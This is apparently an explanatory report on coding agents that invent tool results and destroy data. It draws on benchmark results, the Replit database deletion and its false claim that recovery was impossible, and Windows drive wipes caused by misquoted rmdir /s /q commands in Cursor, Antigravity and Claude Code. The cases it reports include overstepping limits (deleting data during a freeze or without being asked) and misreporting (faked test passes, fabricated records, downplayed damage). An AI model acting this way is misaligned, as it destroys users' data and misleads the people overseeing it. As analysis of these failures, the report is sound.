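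*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes another test, for "input hallucinations", in which the model claims to have tools it was not given or invents the content of missing inputs. When prompts asked for an unavailable tool, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview responded honestly 84.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 89.5% of the time. Opus 4.7's failure rate of about 10% is not comparable to gpt-5-thinking's 11% with broken browsing tools, because Anthropic tested a tool that was never there and OpenAI tested one that had stopped working. Models within one card can be compared because they take the same test. Comparisons between companies or years support only the loose conclusion that newer models invent tools and results less often but still do so.

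### Freezing a run at the risky step

An agent may take a different path in each live run and never reach the step where it would have gone wrong. MIRAGE-Bench, the source of the misdirected password example, avoids this problem by testing models on saved snapshots. Zhang and colleagues ran agents on tasks from existing benchmarks, edited to make trouble likely. They read the runs, discarded failures that hallucination hadn't caused, and looked for steps where the agent had enough information to act correctly but was at risk of hallucinating. They saved everything the model could see at each of these steps, so that any other model could be given the same snapshot and choose the next action.

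The snapshots cover six risky situations. In one, an action has not had its expected effect. In another, the user asks for something the software cannot do, such as filling in a field that does not exist. In a third, colleagues ask questions that the agent has no information to answer. In the run that inspired this third situation, an agent asked a simulated executive for permission to take some code repositories offline, and she asked how long they would be unavailable. The agent replied "1-2 weeks", an estimate with no basis in anything it had seen.

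To get more snapshots, the team had OpenAI's o4-mini write variations on the risky observation. The same model served as judge, reading each agent's stated reasoning along with its action. It gave two points for a faithful action, one for an indecisive action such as continuing to search for the missing field, and none for a hallucination. The rates below are the shares of snapshots that scored zero:

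| Model | Action had no expected effect | Goal was impossible | All situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 65% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 57% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 61% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 46% | 60% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 59% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 37% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 46% | 41% | 32% |
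| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39% | 63% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27% | 41% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 46% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 37% | 35% | 26% |

Impossible goals were hard for every model. Distracting pop-ups had little effect on most models, so the overall figures would be higher without those snapshots. The two DeepSeek results are incomplete because some snapshots were too long for those models.

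The researchers chose moments where agents tend to fail, so these rates do not mean that GPT-4o hallucinates at a third of its steps. The judge agreed with human labels on only 76% of a sample of 160, so differences of two or three points between models are meaningless. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so none of the figures describes a current agent, but anyone can give the same snapshots to a new model.

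Because a frozen run ends after one action, the benchmark cannot show whether an agent that clicks a button that isn't there would recover after the error it would normally get. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that later tests let the runs continue.

### Why models do it

OpenAI's explanation in the GPT-5 card concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a grader scores a model's answers and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well. A model may learn to bluff because bluffing is sometimes rewarded. Suppose the grader gives one point for an answer it accepts and nothing for an admission of failure. On a task the model cannot do, an invented answer that gets past the grader with probability $p$ earns $p$ points on average, so inventing an answer scores better than admitting failure whenever $p$ is above zero. If the grader instead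 gives $r$ points for an honest admission, honesty scores better only when $r$ is greater than $p$. But if $r$ is too high, the model will learn to give up on tasks it could have done.

The value of $p$ depends on what information the grader has. A grader given only the final answer can't tell whether a tool ran. In Gurram's study, a check for matching words accepted 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers, while a program that inspected the actual tool calls and their results accepted 5.6%. When three annotators instead compared answers with short descriptions of the tasks, the majority accepted eight answers from agents that had described plausible results without running any tool. These graders evaluated finished models, so the figures show only that similar graders could reward invented results during training.

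The best evidence that rewards matter is that deception fell sharply after OpenAI rewarded admissions. But o3 and gpt-5-thinking differ in other ways too, and OpenAI did not report results for a version of GPT-5 trained without the new tasks. The change in rewards probably explains part of the improvement, but it is unclear how much.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that this behavior comes from an earlier stage of training, in which models learn to follow instructions in open-ended conversation. Filling gaps with a reasonable guess is often helpful in a chatbot, but an agent that does so may act on something false. When some agents in their study received no response from a user, they made one up and proceeded as if it were real. This fits the researchers' explanation, but they did not test that explanation by training models differently.

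Long contexts may also cause models to invent results more often. Compaction can remove the record of a failed call, and an agent tracking hundreds of results may mix them up. But models also invent results in short contexts. In the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, the model had one tool and at most eight turns, and it gave dishonest responses to about one item in seven even though the failed reply was still in its context.

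### False statements and destructive actions

Most of these experiments measure what a model says. Sethi and colleagues grade an answer to a question, and OpenAI's coding test grades the message that ends the run. MIRAGE-Bench grades actions but never carries them out. A made-up bank balance and a made-up backup would count equally in such tests, though an agent that believed in the backup might go on to delete the original.

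OpenAI measures destructive behaviour separately. The tests in the Astra card place agents in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a destructive outcome in 2.9% of these tests and Astra in none. When the models were given a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, which is the default for users, the rate was 0.0% for all four models tested. The tests don't involve failing tools, so they don't show what an agent does after inventing a result. The Replit case of July 2025 involved both fabricated data and a deleted database, so neither kind of test would have fully captured it. To study the two together, an experimenter would have to break a tool partway through a task, let the agent continue, and compare the state of the system before and after.

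## Replit, July 2025: a deleted database and a wrong claim that it was lost

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, set out to build a commercial application without writing any code himself. He had founded SaaStr, a community for people who run subscription software companies. He used Replit, a website where an agent builds an app from a description in ordinary language, stores its data and puts it online. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the app's database despite instructions to change nothing. The agent then wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered.

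Lemkin posted about the project on X every day, so the dates are fairly reliable. The commands the agent ran are much less certain. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. He posted screenshots of parts of the chat, and most of what they show about the deletion is the agent's later explanation. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

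### Nine days of posts

Gil reports in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that Lemkin began posting on 11 July, aiming to build a working app in 30 days. The next day, Lemkin wrote on his blog that he had built a prototype in a few hours. By day four, according to Gil, the agent was overwriting parts of the app without asking, producing fake reports and adding people who did not exist to the database. It had also written a second, fake algorithm that made the app appear to work.

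He stayed enthusiastic for several more days. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025) quotes his 17 July post calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. He had run up $607.70 in charges in three and a half days, on top of his $25 monthly plan.

His complaints became much sharper on day eight. He wrote that the agent "was lying and being deceptive all day", covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. He also accused it of lying about a unit test, a small program that checks one piece of code. The Register dates this post to 18 July, but TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates it to 17 July, which fits better because 13 July was Lemkin's day four. According to JikGuard's *Bad vibes* (2025), he tried that night to return to an earlier version of the code, failed,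 declared a code freeze (a period in which nobody may change the software) and went to bed.

On Friday 18 July, Lemkin announced that Replit had deleted the entire database "during a code freeze and shutdown". In screenshots described in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission, and it said it had. It listed the losses as records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and at his request rated the severity at 95 out of 100. These counts come from the agent, which had been inventing data all week, but SaaStr repeated them in its own account after the recovery.

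Lemkin reported on 19 July that he had restored the database with Replit's rollback feature. On 20 July he declared another freeze, and wrote that the agent broke it seconds after he posted that no such freeze could be enforced. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded publicly the same day.

### When the agent invented 4,000 people

The agent filled a database with about 4,000 fictional people, which is the best-known detail of the case. Many reports present this as an attempt to hide the deletion. Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) puts the deletion before the fabrication in its headline and says the tool lied "to cover its tracks". Audience Intelligence's *Twelve days into the experiment* also places the fabrication after Lemkin had found the database empty.

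The agent probably invented the people several days before the deletion. The Register took the detail about them from a video Lemkin had posted on LinkedIn. Cybernews quotes the same video, in which Lemkin says he had spent 80 hours vibe coding the previous week, the agent had lied to him all weekend, and it had finally admitted lying on purpose. He says nearly the same things in an episode of the podcast 20VC, which SaaStr summarised. 20VC (2025) released that episode on YouTube on 17 July, the day before Lemkin announced the deletion. The video is therefore probably a clip from the podcast, which would make the weekend he meant 12 and 13 July. Gil also dates the first invented people to around then.

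One line in SaaStr's summary of the episode is evidence against this, because it includes the deletion of "his entire database" among Lemkin's complaints. But the line is not a quotation and the summary is undated, so SaaStr may have written it after 18 July. The line could also refer to an earlier deletion that attracted no attention.

The Register's quote about the famous eleven warnings in capital letters also comes from the LinkedIn video. If the video predates the deletion, Lemkin was not describing eleven orders to leave the database alone. SaaStr's later account says the warnings were about unauthorised code changes during freezes.

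### The empty query results

In the agent's explanation, the deletion began with a mistake about the state of the database. Fortune reported that the agent said it had run unauthorised commands after "panicking" at empty query results. According to Gil, the agent had seen what looked like an empty database.

If no records meet a query's condition, the database returns zero rows and no error. This kind of reply sometimes misled the model that Sethi and colleagues tested. A zero-row result can mean that the table is empty, that the condition was wrong, or that the program had connected to a different database. Counting all the rows in the table would have distinguished the first possibility from the second, and checking the name of the connected database would have tested the third. Neither check changes any data, so the agent could have run both during a freeze.

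If the agent's account is right and the records were still there, its belief that the database was empty would explain why a destructive command seemed acceptable, since rebuilding an empty database destroys nothing. If the database really was empty, something else had already removed the records, and the agent was wrong to say it had deleted them. The first version is more likely, and Masad also said that the agent had deleted the data. But the only account of what prompted the command comes from the agent under questioning, and Lemkin had no way to check its claim that it "panicked".

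### The claim that recovery was impossible

The agent was also wrong about whether the database could be recovered. Lemkin wrote on 19 July that the agent had told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

Replit's "quick start" guide, quoted by The Stack, explained that a rollback returns the app to an earlier checkpoint and discards everything done since, including changes to the database. The agent could have used this to correct its mistake, but Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", TechTarget reports. Without them, the model had only its general knowledge. Ordinary databases often can't undo a deletion without a backup, so the agent's answer was a plausible guess, but it was wrong for Replit's database.

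A user who believed this answer could have lost the data for good. Lemkin might have started collecting the records again, and the longer he worked, the more new work a rollback would have erased, because it discards everything after the checkpoint. He had some reason to believe the agent, since his attempt to restore older code had failed the night before. SaaStr says the false claim "nearly prevented data recovery". Lemkin told Fortune that if it happened again he would challenge the agent's statement. Gemini CLI also declared Gupta's files lost, but he had to search a whole disk to find them, while Lemkin only had to try a feature that Replit already offered.

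Reports differ on who recovered the data. Gil writes that Lemkin retrieved it himself, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both can be true if Lemkin used Replit's rollback, as his post says. Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, still wrote that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, four days after he had posted that he had done so.

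### Deception or confabulation

Lemkin called the agent's false statements lies. The main alternative is confabulation, a neurology term for filling a gap in memory with a false account without intending to mislead. As with the Box run, which term fits depends on whether the agent internally represented its claim as false when it made it.

The false test results are the best evidence of deception. In the thread about the deletion, Lemkin wrote that the agent had claimed its unit tests passed, and that he discovered otherwise only when a batch of processing failed and he pressed it to explain. An agent that runs a test, receives a failure and reports a pass has seen evidence that contradicts its report. The fake algorithm from day four is also hard to explain as an innocent mistake, because an agent that builds a substitute to make an app look functional presumably represents in some way that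 the original does not work. Lemkin also had the agent write an apology letter to Replit's team, and complained that this first letter left out the worst facts.

According to JikGuard, when Lemkin asked Claude what had gone wrong with the tests, it replied that this was "deliberate fabrication" and not a hallucination. The reply is weak evidence of intent, because Lemkin had spent much of the day accusing the model of lying, and agreeing with him was an easy way to continue the conversation.

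The statement about rollback looks much more like confabulation. An agent trying to hide the deletion, or to reduce the blame for it, would have had good reason to restore the data. Telling Lemkin that the loss was permanent made the deletion look worse. The agent also lacked the documentation that would have shown the claim to be false, so it probably had no accurate belief to conceal.

The invented people are harder to classify. Programmers routinely fill unfinished apps with made-up records to check whether the pages work, and a model trained on their code may do the same. It is fair to call this deception if the agent presented the records as SaaStr's real contacts to hide a fault, as Lemkin's complaints suggest, but not if it labelled them as samples. The agent probably invented the people before it deleted the database, so they are not evidence that it tried to hide the deletion.

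Lemkin's explanation changed within about a week. In SaaStr's summary of his next 20VC appearance, he says that Claude tries to do what the user asks the first time, begins to cheat the second time and makes things up the third. He also corrects his use of the word "lies", saying that Claude "speaks truthfully about facts … it has made up", which is close to a definition of confabulation. His three-step rule is an impression from ten days of use, not a measured result, but it is compatible with OpenAI's view that training can reward a model for bluffing when it cannot do a task.

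A complete log would be most useful for examining the agent's claim that the tests had passed. It would show whether the agent ran them before making that claim, and what they returned. If the agent never ran them, it made up the result. The case for deception would be considerably stronger if it ran them and they failed.

### Why the freeze did not hold

In a conventional software team, an administrator can enforce a code freeze by locking the shared copy of the code, so that the system rejects any change. Lemkin's freeze was a message in the chat. It became part of the prompt but did not change which tools the model could call or which calls the harness would execute. Writing the message in capitals or repeating it eleven times might make the model more likely to comply, but the model could still run commands.

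Even a high rate of compliance is not enough over a long project. If each action has an independent chance $q$ of breaking the freeze, the chance of at least one breach in $n$ actions is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If an agent has a one in a thousand chance of breaching an instruction with each action, it has about a 63% chance of breaching it at least once in 1,000 actions. Real errors are not independent, and nobody has measured the per-action chance for Replit's agent, but the calculation shows why an instruction that usually works can still fail over the 100-plus hours Lemkin spent on the project.

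Replit's lack of a chat-only mode made this worse, and SaaStr lists it among the causes of the incident. A user who wanted to discuss plans during a freeze had to do so with an agent that could still edit the app, so any question could lead to a change.

The state of the freeze may also have been ambiguous. According to JikGuard, the agent rewrote core pages on 18 July, to Lemkin's satisfaction, and deleted the database later that day. SaaStr refers to freeze "periods", in the plural. If Lemkin alternated between asking for work and forbidding it, the model had to infer from a long conversation whether the latest ban still applied. A lock outside the conversation would have made that inference unnecessary. The ambiguity would do little to excuse deleting a database, and the agent's later messages acknowledged an instruction to make no more changes without explicit permission.

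### One database for testing and live use

Replit kept a single database for each app, shared by the development and live versions. Lemkin said on 20VC that vibe-coding apps do this "for speed". A beginner can build a page, enter some data and publish the result without setting up a second database or copying anything across. But the agent's test commands act on the live records, so a command to reset the data, which is routine in development, removes what customers see.

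Lemkin did not know that Replit's preview and development versions used the same database. SaaStr admits some fault, and says the possibility never occurred to the team. When people asked Lemkin why he had given the agent access to live data, he replied that he hadn't, and that he had never known it had permission.

The Stack doubts that "production" is the right word for what it calls a quickly made pet project. This is a fair point about the size of the loss, since the app was only nine days old. But Masad used the word too, and any Replit customer whose app shared its database with the agent faced the same risk.

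The shared database may even have helped with the recovery. Replit's guide described a rollback as restoring the development environment, and because the live records were in the same database, a rollback would have restored them too.

### Replit's changes and Lemkin's verdict

Masad wrote on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", in a post reproduced by NDTV. He promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit had begun introducing separate databases over the weekend, but the planning mode was still in development.

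| Fault | Replit's change | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could delete live data | Separate development and production databases, with the agent limited to development by default | The agent can still delete development data |
| The agent gave false information about recovery | Access to Replit's internal documentation, and improved checkpoints with one-click restore | The agent may still misreport what the documentation says |
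| Users could not discuss plans without risking changes | A planning-only mode | A freeze is still only an instruction when the agent is building |

Separate databases are the most important of these changes, because they protect live records even if the agent again mistakes a full database for an empty one. None of the changes makes that mistake less likely. The improvement to rollback is smaller than it sounds, because SaaStr describes the new checkpoints as covering database states and the conversation with the agent, but according to the guide quoted by The Stack, checkpoints already covered both. The agent's new ability to read about rollback was more relevant to Lemkin's problem.

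Lemkin's first reaction to Masad was "Mega improvements - love it!" In a longer, less enthusiastic assessment, SaaStr agreed that separation would have prevented the loss and credited Replit with acting within 72 hours. But it argued that planning mode would not truly enforce a freeze and that other vibe-coding platforms had the same weakness. On 20VC, Lemkin concluded that agents should never be left alone with production data.

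He kept using Replit. On 18 July he wrote that he would never trust it again, but he was back at work on the app the next day. On 22 July he explained that other platforms would probably be no better and that he now knew this one, as Athrappully reports. By late 2025 he had built more than ten production apps with it, and SaaStr (2025), an article about a talk he gave at Replit, described the agent as part of the team. Another of his SaaStr articles calls the agent an ally and "a Pathological Liar", and tells readers to expect it to hallucinate every day.

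## Drives wiped by commands that did not do what the agent intended, 2025–2026

Replit's agent apparently misjudged the state of a database before deleting it. In several cases on Windows computers, agents had identified the folder to delete but misjudged what their command would do, and it deleted far more, sometimes most of a drive.

In most of these cases the command was `rmdir`, which removes a folder in cmd.exe. Agents often add `/s`, which also deletes everything inside the folder, and `/q`, which skips the confirmation prompt. The deleted files do not go to the Recycle Bin. This is an ordinary way to clear out temporary files, but if the target is the root of a drive, `rmdir` deletes everything on the drive except what it lacks permission to delete or what another program is using.

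### The C: drive of 15 June 2026

The best-documented case involves Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A user who had set Cursor to run commands automatically asked the agent to move a project folder from the desktop to the D: drive. According to the user's forum report, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the agent moved the folder and then, without being asked, tried to delete the empty folder left behind. The misquoted command deleted about 200 GB from the C: drive, including most of the installed programs, and the user had to reinstall Windows.

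Cursor's data folders survived, and the user copied them before reinstalling. The user later had another model, GLM-5.2, search the copy. The report therefore includes the stored text of the command, the agent's harmless-sounding description of it ("Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd"), and part of the output. The output was about 95 KB of "access denied" messages for files in folders such as Program Files, which deleting one empty folder would not have produced.

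Cursor replied that the report matched a known Windows problem in which cmd.exe can misread a path when quotation marks are nested. It gave no date for a fix.

### How a quoted path becomes the root

The agent wrote a command for PowerShell, the newer Windows command line, that told it to start cmd.exe. Two programs with different rules therefore parsed the same text. PowerShell must parse a command before passing anything to an external program, which may then apply its own quoting rules (Microsoft scripting blog, 2011).

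With the path shortened to `c:\old`, the deletion command in Cursor's records was:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"c:\old\""
```

The model's command was meant to pass the path to cmd.exe in quotation marks, so that any spaces in it would be preserved. Because the whole command was already in quotation marks, the model put a backslash before each inner mark, as in Node.js. PowerShell treats the backslash as an ordinary character. Its escape character is the backtick, as Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) points out in its account of a similar loss.

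| Characters | What the model meant | How PowerShell reads them |
|---|---|---|
| `"` | Start of the command for cmd.exe | Start of a piece of text |
| `rmdir /s /q` and a space | The deletion command | Part of the text |
| `\` | The next quotation mark belongs to the text | A backslash, part of the text |
| `"` | Start of the path | End of the text |
| `c:\old` | The folder to delete | Start of a second, separate piece of text |
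| `\` | The next quotation mark belongs to the text | A backslash at the end of the path |
| `""` | End of the path, then end of the command | An empty piece of text, which adds nothing |

PowerShell now has two pieces of text, `rmdir /s /q \` and `c:\old\`, where the model meant one. It puts the first back in quotation marks because it contains spaces, and starts cmd.exe with this line:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \" c:\old\
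```

The next step follows a rule in Microsoft's *cmd*, the reference page for the program. Cmd.exe keeps the quotation marks only under certain conditions, one of which is that the text between them is the name of an executable file. That is not the case here, so cmd.exe strips the two marks, keeps what follows them, and runs:

```
rmdir /s /q \ c:\old\
```

`rmdir` accepts several folders separated by spaces. The first is now a lone backslash, which in Windows means the root of the current drive, and the second is the folder the agent intended to delete.

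This account is a reconstruction, because the user's records contain the original command and the output but not the two lines in between. The output fits the reconstruction well, because the file names in the error messages begin with `\PROGRA~1`, a short form of Program Files, and have no drive letter, as expected if the target was `\`. The user thought cmd.exe had reduced the path to `C:\`, but that would not explain the missing drive letter.

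Cursor described the same general cause to another user, who reported losing about 300 GB after asking the agent to clean some caches. In the thread, *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, Cursor said that the two shells interpret quotation marks and backslashes differently, which can reduce the path to the root of the drive. It added that Cursor had a sandbox on macOS and Linux but not on Windows. Notebookcheck gives a matching explanation for a drive wiped by OpenAI's Codex, so the fault is not specific to Cursor.

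A similar stray backslash may have sent Anuraag Gupta's files to C:\ in the Gemini CLI case. His files survived because the misdirected command moved them, whereas a deletion command with the same mistake would have erased them.

Updating PowerShell is unlikely to help. *Add a Windows mode for native commands* (JamesWTruher, 2021) proposed that PowerShell 7 keep the old way of passing text to cmd.exe to match PowerShell 5, and the project accepted the change. Blocking one pattern of quotation marks would not be enough either. In *Agent Shell*, a Cursor user traces a wiped drive to a backslash just before the closing quotation mark of a path. In *Cursor agent left repository and deleted local Documents folder*, Cursor warns that the two shells handle brackets inconsistently in folder names such as `[locale]` and `(auth)`, which are common in web projects. Cursor has settings that stop some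 deletions from running automatically, but it acknowledged in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* that they do not yet cover every variant.

### Two Antigravity cases with weaker evidence

The case that drew the most press attention is much less well documented. On 27 November 2025, Antigravity, Google's agent-based code editor, wiped the D: drive of a Greek photographer and graphic designer. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies him only as Tassos M, at his request. He was building an app to rate photographs and sort them into folders. Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* reports that he needed to restart the app's server, which meant clearing a cache, and asked the agent to do it. He was using Turbo mode, which runs commands without approval. He tried and failed to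 recover the drive, but had most of the files on another one. Google told The Register that it was "actively investigating", and a later AI Incident Database entry records no findings.

That entry, AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026), gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`, but the fault reconstructed above produces a bare backslash with no drive letter. The model may have written the root of the drive itself, perhaps because it got the project's location wrong. Or the command that ran may have had a bare backslash, and the agent added the letter when it described the loss. A How-To Geek article, also stored in the AI Incident Database, bases its account of the command on logs "the AI itself reviewed". The cause is unknown without the original tool call.

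In July 2026, OpenAI employee Thibault Sottiaux described a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted files through Codex. He said the model most often tried to redirect `$HOME`, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The second Antigravity case comes from a post on Google's developer forum, *Antigravity AI agent wiped my entire hard drive C:/*. On 21 July 2026, the agent was downloading scientific journals in bulk when one download failed. The user told it to stop, delete the working folders it had created in that session and start again. The agent deleted much of the C: drive instead, and Windows no longer worked properly.

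In a message that the user posted later, the agent said that it had reviewed its log and that it had run `rmdir /s /q \`. The command matches the reconstruction, and a bare backslash is an odd detail to invent, so a quoting error is the most likely cause. But the user did not post the log, so the agent is the only source for the command.

The user's account also changed. In the first post, the user called the loss total and irreversible and said that the agent had acted without asking. In a later post, the user said that most of the files had been in the cloud and were back, and complained that Antigravity asked for permission so often that people learned to click "approve". It is therefore unclear whether the user had approved this command. Several other users replied, some blaming the user, but the thread shows no reply from Google.

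After the deletion, the agent gave the user sound advice, which was to turn the computer off and look for synced copies in OneDrive. Gemini CLI and Replit's agent had both wrongly told their users that the data could not be recovered.

### Retrying with a stronger command

Some of these deletions began with a smaller failure. In another Cursor report from 2026, *Agent wiped D*, a user had the agent wrap a website in a desktop app and later asked it to delete the files it had downloaded for the job. The deletion failed because the app was still running, and Windows locks the files of a running program. The agent then tried `rmdir /s /q` through PowerShell and cmd.exe with faulty quotation marks, and about 80 GB disappeared from the D: drive, including almost all the user's projects. Cursor called it a bug it was tracking and suggested recovery tools, but the user reported that the data could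 not be recovered.

The first delete failed because the files were locked, which meant that a program was using them. The agent needed to close the app, which a stronger delete command does not do. Folders that other programs were using survived even the wipe of the whole drive, so the retry would probably have failed to delete the app even with correct quotation marks. The user did not post the agent's reasoning, but its next action suggests that it blamed the command rather than the locked files.

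Changing commands also added a new risk. In *Agent ran rmdir /s /q on Windows and deleted user profile data*, the agent first tried to remove a subfolder with `Remove-Item`, PowerShell's own deletion command, which only PowerShell has to interpret. When that failed, apparently because a file was in use, the agent switched to `rmdir` through cmd.exe, so a second program had to interpret the path. The user lost most of their personal files, including the desktop and documents folders. A quoting error is the probable cause, but the user described the steps as approximate and did not post the exact command.

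Two more reports follow this sequence:

- In *Possible catastrophic deletion triggered by Remove-Item path expansion in Cursor*, a user lists several commands that the agent tried on one folder with square brackets in its name. The fourth was `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"...\""`, the same form as in the June case. The user lost the F: drive and suspected `Remove-Item`, but the known fault in the `rmdir` command is a better explanation.
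- On 13 May 2026 a user on a live Windows server gave Cursor's agent a one-word instruction, "sync". The agent ran into a permission problem with a file or folder and tried to solve it with `rd /s /q`, a shorter name for the same command. About 250 GB disappeared, according to *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*. Cursor asked for the exact command, which the user said they had but had not posted.

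These reports can't show how often agents escalate this way, but they do show that the step after a failure deserves more care than the first attempt, because an agent that has misunderstood the failure will choose its next command based on that misunderstanding. Cursor told the user who lost their personal files that it was working on models that do not escalate to `/s /q` unless clearly needed.

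### Junctions and the 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, so this account relies on press reports, beginning with TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* on 25 September. The deletion started in the right folder and then continued outside it, without any quoting error.

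The developer gave the agent 11 repair jobs on software for analysing historical prices of stock options. The agent was to work on copies and leave the original files alone. According to a second article, TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, ten jobs went smoothly. The last required the agent to replace an old test copy of the project with a new one. The old copy contained 614 junctions.

A junction is a folder that points to another folder on the same computer. Suppose the test copy has a junction called `prices` that points to the live project's `prices` folder. Anyone who opens it sees the live files, not a second copy. This saves space but makes deletion dangerous. A recursive delete removes the files in a folder, does the same in each subfolder, and then removes the empty folders. It should remove a junction without entering it. If it treats the junction as an ordinary subfolder, it deletes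 the live files.

The agent had tried to prevent this. It wrote its own clean-up script in the programming language Python, with a safeguard against following symbolic links, another kind of pointer, as Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports. Windows treats junctions as something different. In a Python bug report, Fauske, in *shutil.rmtree fails*, compared the results of two common tests, which are the ones a script like this would be likely to use:

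| Item | Is it a symbolic link? | Is it a directory? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary folder | No | Yes |
| Symbolic link to a folder | Yes | No |
| Junction | No | Yes |

A junction looks the same as an ordinary folder on these tests. The press reports don't include the script, so we can only guess which tests it used, but mistaking a junction for a folder would produce the reported result. The script removed 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the test copy.

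Experienced programmers have made the same mistake. *Ant doesn't detect windows junctions as symlinks* (Coene, 2022) reported it in Ant, an established tool for building software. Python's standard function for deleting a folder and its contents once followed junctions too, but Sun (2021) confirmed in *shutil.rmtree follows junctions on windows* that it now treats them as links. A later change, *Add isjunction methods for checking if a path is a junction*, gave Python a separate test for junctions. The agent could have avoided the problem by using the standard deletion function in a recent version of Python. Even `rmdir /s`, which did the damage in the other cases, removes a junction without following it.

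The agent wrongly believed that its script could not reach files outside the test copy. It had identified pointers as a danger and written code to handle them, which may have made the belief seem more justified than it was. A quick test on a folder containing one junction would have exposed the error.

The script also deleted most of the project's Git data, which made the loss worse. Git records earlier versions of files, normally in a folder inside the project. The project's Git index still listed 7,221 file paths, but the stored contents were gone, and the developer apparently had no copy on another machine. TechRadar reports no response from Anthropic.

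### Why a check after the command comes too late

After Gemini CLI moved Gupta's files, checking the destination could have shown that they were missing from it while they still existed elsewhere. After a deletion, a check can only reveal the damage.

In the June case, the agent ended the line that started `rmdir` with a short Python command to check whether the desktop folder still existed. The expected result was `False`, but the check would also return `False` if the whole drive had been wiped, because that would remove the folder too. A useful check would also have looked for something that should still exist, such as the rest of the desktop, though even that would have run only after `rmdir` had finished.

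An agent often sees a command's output only when the command ends, and a large deletion can take many minutes. The user gives 21:56 as the time of the June command, and Cursor's log recorded at 22:09 and 22:18 that folders it was watching had been deleted. If those entries belong to the same deletion, it ran for more than 20 minutes. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe reports another Antigravity case, in which the agent said that an `rd /s /q` command had been running for over 16 minutes and had deleted the project's source code. The model could not have stopped either command partway, but a harness that monitored the output as it arrived might have.

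Agents also respond differently once they see the damage. Claude Code told the developer by name to stop and read its message because it had broken something. In the June case, Cursor's agent wrote in its reasoning that a quoting problem had deleted the C:\ root, and then that the move had succeeded. The user reported finding this note only later, in the backup. The user whose server lost 250 GB says the agent read output listing deletions in the server's websites folder, played it down in its reasoning and kept working. That user did not publish the logs, so the claim is unconfirmed. An early warning gives the user a better chance of recovering deleted files, because further writes to the drive can overwrite them.

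The chance of recovering deleted files is often small. Cursor says in *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C* that recovery tools usually fail on solid-state drives because of TRIM, which lets the drive erase the space deleted files occupied. The user who asked for a cache clean-up recovered 250 GB with one such tool, but most of the files were corrupted. To prevent the loss, the agent would have had to check the target as `rmdir` would receive it before running the command, because the path the model wrote in the June case was correct.

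## Production systems mistaken for copies, 2026

Most of the Windows deletions went wrong because software misread a command after the agent had written it. Agents have also destroyed live systems with commands that ran exactly as written, because the agents were wrong about which system a command would act on or what it would do there.

### How Terraform keeps track of what exists

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the production system of DataTalks.Club, a community that runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, published a post-mortem in his newsletter as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He also described the night in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

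The system ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Grigorev managed it with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources such as databases, servers and networks. The user describes the resources they want, and Terraform compares that description with the state file, its record of the resources it already manages. `terraform plan` lists the differences, `terraform apply` makes the changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes every resource recorded in the state file.

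If $D$ is the set of resources in the description and $S$ the set in the state file, then

$$\text{apply creates } D \setminus S \text{ and deletes } S \setminus D, \qquad \text{destroy deletes } S$$

Either set can differ from what exists in the cloud. Terraform checks the resources in its state file against the real ones, but it doesn't search the account for others. If a live database is missing from the state file, Terraform won't delete it, but it will try to create a second one.

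### From duplicates to production

Grigorev was moving a second website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. Claude advised him to create a separate Terraform project for it, but he added it to the existing one to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had recently changed laptops and assumed that the state file was in S3, AWS's online storage. It was still on the old machine, so Terraform on the new laptop had no record of the existing infrastructure.

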